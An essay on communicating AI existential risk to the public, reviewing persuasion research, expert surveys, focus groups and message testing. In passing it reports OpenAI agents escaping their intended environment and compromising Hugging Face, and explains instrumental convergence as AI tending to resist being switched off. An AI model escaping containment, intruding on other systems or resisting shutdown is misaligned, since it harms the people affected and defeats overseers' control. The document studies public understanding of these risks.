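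The comparison with climate reporting holds much better for particular facts. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in 2026, and a programme that gave equal time to someone who denied it would create the same kind of false balance. Whether to support a pause depends partly on evidence about the danger, but also on how much delay to a cancer treatment is acceptable, which cannot be settled by counting experts. Equal time for supporters and opponents of a pause can therefore be fair even if most experts are on one side.

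In a single news story, a reporter might describe the attacks, repeat Amodei's forecast and mention the proposals for a slowdown. The account of the attacks doesn't need an opposing view, but the reporter should indicate how many people share the forecast and give the best argument on each side of the proposals.

### Answering an objection or leaving it unanswered

The research on two-sided messages mostly concerns health, advertising and politics rather than AI. The persuasion researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis, which he summarised in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Messages that raised objections and refuted them were slightly more persuasive than messages that ignored them, with an average correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. Mentioning objections without refuting them was slightly less persuasive than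 ignoring them (-0.05 across 65 studies). If persuasiveness were measured on a scale like IQ, the gain would be about two and a half points and the loss about one and a half.

O'Keefe's explanation is that mentioning an objection gives the audience a reason to disagree, while answering it adds a reason to discount the objection. Some listeners may also assume that a speaker who doesn't answer has no answer.

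These averages are a poor guide to any particular message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants. The average difference was almost exactly zero. They calculated that the next similar study would probably find a difference between -0.277 and 0.273, so the two-sided message could do clearly better or clearly worse. That calculation combined messages that answered objections with messages that left them unanswered, and the effects of the two kinds partly cancel out. But they found similarly wide ranges for nearly all of the 30 design choices they examined, and taking account of the circumstances hardly narrowed them. A campaigner who answers every objection has slightly better odds on average, but may still persuade fewer people than with a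 one-sided message.

### The AI Impacts survey

One small study did use arguments about AI. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, set out the main reasons for concern on the website of AI Impacts, a research group, with a few counterarguments under each. While writing it they showed the arguments to about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the largest, and described the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*

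Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. Ten of the arguments were real, and the eleventh was a control. The control had the same introduction, which described it as an argument that AI "might threaten humanity", but the text said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

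In the first round, the counterarguments appeared under each argument. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If people had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split this uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. Many of those who lowered their estimates had also called the argument fairly compelling, which puzzled Grace and Young until they suspected that the counterarguments were the reason. They removed the counterarguments for the largest round, in which 20 per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent didn't change them. For the real arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

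That is a small rise, and the way people entered their answers had a big effect on the results. People who used a slider moved more in both directions, probably because they couldn't find the same spot twice. People who chose from buttons marked with ranges gave much lower estimates before reading any argument. Young suspects that the buttons for "under 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made low answers seem more acceptable.

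The music argument is another reason for caution. Only two of the real arguments did worse at raising people's estimates, and only two were rated more compelling. All eleven had average ratings between 2 and 3. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. Some of the changes in estimates were evidently noise, and some people may have rated the music argument highly for what it said about music.

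The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, was the worst at raising participants' estimates of the risk of extinction. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but their own estimates averaged 24 per cent, with a median of 11. Many were therefore learning that experts were less worried than they were, and it was sensible for them to lower their estimates.

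Grace and Young call the poll "small and scrappy" and say they did no careful analysis or error checking. They also compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning who saw the counterarguments, so the rounds may have differed in other ways. The drop in the first round looks much bigger than O'Keefe's average for unanswered objections, so luck may have exaggerated it. A reader of the post suggested following each counterargument with a response. The reader wrote that this might simply reverse the effect again, or it might cancel the effect of merely seeing that a counterargument exists and leave people to judge the argument itself.

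### A public event at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied an audience that did hear replies to the counterarguments. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and Soares took questions from the audience for about another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that large language models learn from human data, and so may be better than earlier kinds of AI at interpreting human goals and values.

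About 180 people came, and 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after. It asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on "largely unimpeded". The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, a shift of about 6 points. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 went up. The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

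| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, but only two experts changed their views, so this is little more than a guess. People also became more confident in their answers, and newcomers' confidence rose most.

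The audience was friendly. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and on average they arrived thinking that disaster was about as likely as not. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Others may have felt pressure to give the answer that seemed expected. Kestin and Soares mention both the self-selection and the social pressure. There was also no control group, so nobody can tell whether the objections and replies made the talk more persuasive, less persuasive or neither. Kestin and Soares were also the speaker and the questioner, so they were measuring the effect of their own event.

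Estimates fell when people read unanswered objections and rose when they heard a speaker answer them, which is consistent with O'Keefe's averages. But the two studies are weak evidence for this pattern because they differ in almost every other way. One tested a short written argument on members of the public, and the other tested an hour with a well-known author on people who had come to hear him. The evidence for answering objections about AI still comes mainly from studies of other subjects.

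### Which objections to include

A campaigner who decides that the best tactic is to raise objections and refute them may be tempted to choose weak ones. A pamphlet that answers only "robots can't have feelings" is technically a two-sided message, but its readers learn nothing about the real dispute.

A better rule is to include an objection if informed people hold it and it would change the reader's conclusion if it were right. Kestin's point about language models meets both conditions. So does the objection that defenders will have AI too, because if they keep up with the attackers, Amodei's botnet forecast is probably wrong. "AI can't do anything by itself" doesn't qualify because it is out of date. If readers still believe it, the writer should correct it as a mistake rather than present it as the other side of the debate. "The companies are just hyping their products" doesn't qualify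 either, because it is about motives, and it belongs in a discussion of whom to trust.

The rule also applies to reassuring columns. A column about how little damage OpenAI's agents did should mention that later agents will be more capable. A writer with room for only one objection should choose the one that would change the conclusion most.

Writers who want to inform also need to be careful with replies, because whoever speaks last has an advantage. The reply should be one that serious people give, and the reader should learn whether it settles the matter. An invented example:

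> Today's AI models learn from human writing, so they may understand what people want better than earlier designs would have. People who worry about AI reply that a model can understand what people want without sharing their goals. Researchers disagree about how well training can give a model those goals.

Some objections have no good reply. An honest writer leaves them standing, even if that makes the message slightly less persuasive.

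Some readers will finish such a message less worried than they began, which isn't a failure if the aim was to inform them. Someone whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls from 50 per cent to 20 may understand the subject much better than before, and so may someone whose estimate rises from 1 per cent to 20. Nobody knows the right figure, so a rise or fall in people's estimates can't show whether they have learned anything. Asking them to explain the main objection and the reply in their own words would be more useful. Grace and Young asked people whether they understood the argument, but most people will say yes.

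## Choosing experts and describing what they believe

Most people can't test a claim about frontier AI for themselves, so they judge the person who makes it. Source credibility depends on whether the speaker understands the subject and whether the speaker is telling the truth, and a speaker can have one quality without the other. For example, a mechanic who says that a car needs new brakes knows about brakes but earns money by fitting them, while the owner's brother has nothing to sell but may know little about cars.

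### What each kind of speaker knows

| Speaker | What they usually know | What they may not know | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | How AI systems work and how to judge a study | What unreleased models can do | Grants, consulting work and shares, including money from AI companies or safety charities |
| Company leaders | Unreleased models, incidents and plans | How their safeguards look to an outsider | Shares, plans to raise money, rules they are lobbying for |
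| Former employees | What they saw before they left | What has happened since | Shares they still hold, their new employer, any agreement that limits what they can say |
| Campaigners | The arguments and the policy proposals | How the newest systems work, unless they have a technical background | The policy they want, their funders, any book they are selling |
| Officials | Law, diplomacy and sometimes secret intelligence | The technology | Their government's position, and past or planned jobs in the industry |

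An expert's knowledge is also limited to particular subjects. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Jacob Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. That experience makes him a good source on how the two companies build models, but it gives him no special knowledge of whether China would honour a treaty.

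Officials tend to have the opposite strengths. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's objection to a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A Treasury official may well know more than a computer scientist about what a foreign government will do, but the official is also defending the administration's own policy. The audience should hear both points.

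The word "expert" can hide such differences. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI, and more than 80 per cent expected its governance to be fragmented in 2035. They are well placed to judge that, but a headline that called them "AI experts" would suggest that they build AI.

### Are company warnings self-serving?

There is a stronger case for distrusting company leaders than the slogan about "hyping their products". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is about to sell shares to the public. Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring rival companies to adopt tests that Anthropic already uses.

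Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. He mainly objects to Amodei's remedy, which he thinks leaves the industry to police itself. Someone could accept all of this and still believe that AI is dangerous, because a person can be right about a danger and also profit from selling protection against it.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, adds that companies may have a financial motive to slow down, because investors may not want them to spend billions on a race to build the biggest models.

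One reply is that some company statements go against the speaker's interest. Courts have long given extra weight to admissions that harm the person who makes them. It is less clear what counts as an admission here, since investors can also take "our technology could end the world" as a sign that the technology is powerful. What a company gives up is a better guide than what it says. A restaurant owner loses money by shutting his kitchen for a week, but not by saying that kitchens are dangerous. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A pause like this is harder to dismiss as advertising than an essay is, although a company may also pause because it fears lawsuits.

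The other reply is that people with different interests agree. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that employees of competing companies jointly asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Staff at Anthropic's rivals would be unlikely to support a plan that helped only Anthropic. But these employees all have a stake in the industry, and they did not say that it was time to slow development.

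Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they learned from one another. Christiano and Amodei both used to work at OpenAI, and in 2016 they co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety. Karpf calls AI safety "a very small world". Academics' views are better evidence, because most academics gain nothing from Anthropic's share price. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment was at least 5 per cent both in universities and in industry.

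A company leader's interests should therefore lower the weight of his word, but they don't make it evidence of the opposite. The same is true of an executive who says that AI is perfectly safe, since he sells it too. A writer can state the interest in a clause ("Amodei, whose company sells AI and is about to go public") and then give evidence that doesn't depend on the leader's word.

### Three chief executives and one incident

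*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which the research firm Engagious compared these two kinds of support, a warning from a company leader and an event. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences they like. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, in two rounds.

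The July script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive) and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Both groups liked the script's six policies, such as government testing and compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says that participants no longer saw warnings about future dangers as fearmongering.

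The likely reason is that believing the incident requires less trust. A conservative who dislikes Musk, Altman and Amodei has to take their word for a forecast, whereas the intrusion has already happened. But the comparison is weak evidence. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. Nobody assigned people to scripts at random, and the August participants had been exposed to several more weeks of AI news. Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which did better, and added an admission that the risks sounded like Hollywood. Participants mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

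People also drew conclusions from the incident that it can't prove. It shows that an AI system can break out of a test and into another company's computers, but not that one will take over the world. A writer who uses the story to make extinction plausible should explain the steps that would lead from such a break-in to extinction.

### A scientist or a journalist

A much better-designed experiment found that the messenger hardly mattered. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups each read a short text about AI and the environment. The text was either positive (AI saves energy) or negative (AI uses a lot of energy), and came from either a scientist or a news outlet. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from -100 to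 100.

| Text | Change when a scientist was the source | Change when a news outlet was the source |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 points | +20.7 points |
| Negative | -28.4 points | -30.4 points |

The content of the text made a large difference, but its source affected only one of the many outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, which was how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. They also cite an earlier study of home heating in which four messengers, who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, did equally well.

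This doesn't contradict Engagious. The journalist in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both sources relied on the same knowledge, and neither had a financial interest. The experiment didn't test a source who did, such as a chief executive with shares in the company. It was also about electricity, which people may find easier to picture than losing control of AI. It does suggest that a communicator with a clear, accurate text doesn't need to spend weeks looking for a professor to present it.

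### When a scientist takes a side

Many scientists worry that they will lose their reputation for honesty if they support a policy. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. The mildest statement only gave information, and the strongest endorsed a specific policy.

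The scientist's credibility was about equally high for five of the six statements, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. None of the statements significantly changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

Scientists therefore seem to have more freedom to advocate policies than they fear, but endorsing some policies does damage their credibility. The experiment can't show why nuclear power was one of them, or whether the public would react to a scientist endorsing a pause in AI development as they did to carbon limits or to nuclear power. An AI researcher who wants to endorse a pause can reduce the risk to their credibility by separating their estimate of the danger from their support for the policy: "I think the chance of losing control is about 10 per cent. I also support a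 pause, but that depends on how you value the benefits we'd delay, and I'm no more of an expert on that than you are."

### One expert's number

Individual estimates spread quickly because they are short and come with a name. After Coxon resigned, CBS News reported an Anthropic colleague's estimate under the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), which left out that the researcher meant within ten years. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a rival company, gave a figure of at least 10 per cent and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

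Other figures are much higher. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These estimates are for different questions, so it would be a mistake to report them as "estimates from 10 to 70 per cent". If Williams also thought governments were 80 per cent likely to step in, and that this would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 14 per cent. As with any forecast, a report of an estimate needs to state the event, the period and the condition.

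People who publicly volunteer an estimate of the risk from advanced AI are not representative of researchers in general. A researcher who puts the risk at 1 per cent seldom posts about it, and broadcasters rarely make such an estimate a headline. Finding out what researchers in general think requires surveying many of them.

### How to report an expert survey

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent. They offered $50 for taking part, and their invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not its risks.

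The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three questions about extinction to see how much wording mattered. Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What researchers estimated the chance of | People | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
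| The same outcome, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same outcome, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is the ordinary average. Suppose five researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 20 and 52 per cent. Their median is 5 and their mean is 16, although none of them said 16. The two most pessimistic answers raise the mean but not the median. The survey showed a similar pattern.

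"Experts say 5 per cent", which is the median, is therefore misleading on its own because it sounds like an agreed figure, when 47 per cent of researchers gave a chance of 10 per cent or more. "Experts say 16 per cent", which is the mean, is also misleading, because more than half of them gave less than 10. Campaigners have an obvious reason to prefer the mean and sceptics to prefer the median, so a reader who sees only one should look for the other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean of 14.4 per cent for "extinction risk within 100 years" but not the median of 5. It mentions that individual estimates run from almost zero to near certainty, but leaves out disempowerment, which was half of the question.

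In the third row of the table, the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI by any means, as it was in 2022. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but a writer should still quote the survey question along with the estimate.

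Kestin and Soares compared their Harvard audience, whose median answer was 50 per cent before the talk, with the researchers. Their question added the assumption that companies would be largely unimpeded, and it asked the audience to choose from ranges, whereas the researchers had typed in a number. They warn that these changes may account for part of the gap.

Another doubt is that, with a response rate of 15 per cent, worried researchers may have been keener to reply. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, answers that only about 10 per cent of participants had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", the median was also 5 per cent. And 95 per cent of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. These points support the median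 well, but they are less useful for defending the mean, which a small number of very worried people can move.

Grace and colleagues say that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting in general. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in the best mathematics journals. By October 2026 OpenAI had released a collection of mathematical manuscripts, and Klainerman cites a mathematician who said the company had "annihilated my field of research". The researchers badly underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics, but this doesn't show whether they also underestimated the danger.

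A short report of the survey might read:

In October 2023, researchers led by Katja Grace surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. The respondents were experts on AI but not on forecasting. Some were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Half said 5 per cent or less, but nearly half said at least 10 per cent. The mean was 16 per cent because a minority gave much higher figures.

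### Newer surveys

The date of a survey matters because it can be much earlier than the date of the publication that reports it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version of their survey in October 2025, two years after respondents had answered the questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues appeared in March 2026, but the 4,260 researchers who took part responded in June and July 2024.

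O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, think that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. They instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into topics. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. In a separate question, 87 per cent said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

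Karanam, a member of the team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because people could name only one top worry, and somebody who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may reasonably worry more about fake news, which is already here. By the same reasoning, researchers wouldn't be concerned about privacy (4 per cent) or biased algorithms (4.5 per cent). Nearly half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 3 per cent put existential risk first. Campaigners can truthfully cite the first figure and sceptics the second, but an honest writer with enough room should include both.

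The two teams disagree even about the response rate, which O'Donovan and colleagues report as 7.6 per cent and Grace puts at 4 per cent. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. The higher rate counts everyone who started, while the lower one counts only those included in the analysis.

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current rate and 38 per cent a faster rate.

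Opinion has probably moved towards caution, which would be unsurprising after the events of 2026. But the difference between 35 per cent and "more than half" isn't a reliable measure of that change. A researcher could have been happier with slower progress in 2023 without favouring any action to bring it about, and the two surveys may not have reached the same kind of researcher. The newer result also can't replace the 5 per cent median as an estimate of how large the risk is, because it concerns what to do about the risk.

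### Which experts to count

Surveys of AI researchers include many people who build AI but have never studied the arguments about its dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as money, computing power and not being switched off. This idea is one of the main reasons for expecting an AI to resist control.

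Asking specialists in AI safety has the opposite drawback, since many of them chose the field because they were already worried. A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which polled people at an invitation-only summit, complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing their ideas and had given them memos to read. The organisers then presented the guests' answers as the views of the field's leaders.

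Professional forecasters are a third group that writers can cite. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, forecasters with excellent records gave a median chance of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 per cent. The forecasters have a better record of prediction, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and they answered before or shortly after ChatGPT came out. No choice among these groups is neutral, so a writer should name the group rather than just write "experts".

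### Consensus messages when experts are divided

A consensus message tells people how many experts agree, such as 97 per cent of climate scientists. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on such messages. A single message raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the facts by only 0.12.

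Those experiments concerned climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, where scientists mostly agree and many people don't realise it. Experts have no such agreement about existential risk from AI, and the expert-opinion argument did poorly in the AI Impacts survey, which suggests that the public may already be more worried than the researchers. It is false that most experts believe AI will destroy us, and telling people that experts put the risk at 5 per cent may reassure more of them than it alarms.

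Most AI researchers agree on some points. In the 2023 survey, 70 per cent wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more, and 86 per cent thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. In Field's survey, 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A campaigner can honestly quote any of these figures, as long as the audience doesn't come away thinking that the same majority expects a catastrophe or wants a pause.

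It is accurate to say that AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe and that most of them don't think it is negligible. In the survey, 58 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. That statement is a weaker slogan than "97 per cent", but a sceptic who looks up the survey will find that it is true.

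## Choosing the theme and the tone

A trusted speaker still has to decide which of AI's risks to talk about and how frightening to sound. Extinction would be the worst outcome, but people find it easier to imagine losing a job or worrying about a child. Some campaigners therefore advise communicators, even those whose main worry is extinction, to talk about jobs and children.

### Six themes in competition

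That recommendation is based largely on a test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in October 2025 for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI, and the campaign agency Blue State. They wanted to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans then answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

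Messages about jobs ranked as the most persuasive, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

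The simplest way to score such a test is to subtract the "least" choices from the "most" choices and divide by the number of times the message appeared, which was about 3,500 here. With invented figures for two messages:

| Message | Times shown | Chosen as most compelling | Chosen as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 3,500 | 1,225 | 525 | +0.20 |
| Extinction | 3,500 | 595 | 1,295 | -0.20 |

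Every question adds one "most" and one "least", so the scores of the 18 messages average about zero. Some messages have to score below zero, and one has to come last, even if people find all of them convincing.

The ranking also can't show whether a message changes anyone's mind. Suppose the jobs message would persuade 12 people in 100 to write to their representative and the extinction message would persuade 10. The extinction message could still rank last, despite being nearly as persuasive. It could also rank last if neither message persuaded anyone and people liked the jobs message better. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that messages about existential risk are "ineffective" with the general public, but their test shows only that people preferred the other messages.

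Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could write on a theme. Mental health did badly mostly because of one message, in which a speaker said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The other two averaged about zero. Perhaps a better writer could have written more effective messages about existential risk too.

The focus groups that accompanied the test gave reason for caution about the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

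### Why existential risk came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, and admit that no experiment on AI has confirmed any of them.

One argument against talking about extinction is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, they respond to such reminders by defending their self-esteem and worldview, so a slogan like "everyone dies" would catch their attention and then put them off. The evidence for this is poor. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples of people who had seen frightening messages, mostly about health, and 89 of those messages mentioned death. It tested three of the theory's predictions and found support for none. The predictions were fairly narrow, for instance that mentioning death would work better if researchers waited before measuring the result, so the theory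 could still be right about extinction. But messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also involve death, did better than messages about inequality. And in the friendly Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, estimates of the risk rose after an hour on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, and so find fast AI timelines unrealistic. If this were the main obstacle, simply giving people the date should help. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which Menon and Zhang told people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the early date were not significantly more alarmed than people given the late one. They may not have believed the date, and the experiment was only about jobs, but the result gives communicators little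 reason to expect much from explaining exponential growth.

The best explanation is that people respond to themes they can connect with their own lives. Most adults have worked for a living and everyone has been a child, but nobody has lived through a machine takeover. Even so, people without children ranked the children theme second, and people over 65, many of whom have retired, responded strongly to the jobs theme. People may therefore respond to harm they can picture, whether or not it would affect them.

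Many people may also simply think other problems are more urgent. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines opposition to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. In an earlier survey, 59 per cent of Americans had agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked about 1,100 more people to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed.

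| Reason for disagreeing | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 3% |

Some comments contained more than one reason. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43 per cent against 28 per cent), and climate change came up often.

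People don't always know why they believe something, and somebody who hated thinking about death might well say that climate change was more urgent. The participants also came from an online panel, and Rethink Priorities didn't weight their answers to match the population. Still, one change the comments suggest is to describe the danger without the statement's comparison to pandemics and nuclear war, which gave people something extra to disagree with. Several objected that AI was "not nuclear war bad", which leaves open how bad they thought it was. Rethink Priorities doesn't know whether the comparison makes people less worried overall.

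The other change is to explain why people should act before the danger arrives. Many people saw no need to act because AI wasn't dangerous yet. One wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". The behaviour of AI agents in 2026 has weakened that objection, but a reader may still think extinction is decades away. A writer could reply that even if AI this dangerous is ten years off, it may take that long to develop reliable tests and negotiate a treaty.

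However, believing in the danger doesn't make people treat it as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from early summer 2026. About 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and nearly everyone who expected extinction put other issues first.

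### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Some read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

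The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on views of present harms was less consistent:

| How people rated present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | | -0.42 | +0.11 |

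If worry about extinction crowded out other worries, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few striking results will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the only clear effect in the table was the rise of 0.18, the opposite of what distraction would produce. In every group, people thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

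The paper's title slightly overstates its results, which show no consistent distraction among people who have just read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ministers, funders and editors have limited time and money, and might neglect present harms even if the public doesn't. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide harms that researchers have already documented. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is sceptical of the distraction argument but accepts that talk of extinction could distract if it were very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms. Communicators can easily avoid all three, and mocking people who worry about deepfakes is a bad way to persuade them to worry about extinction.

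### What messages about familiar harms achieve

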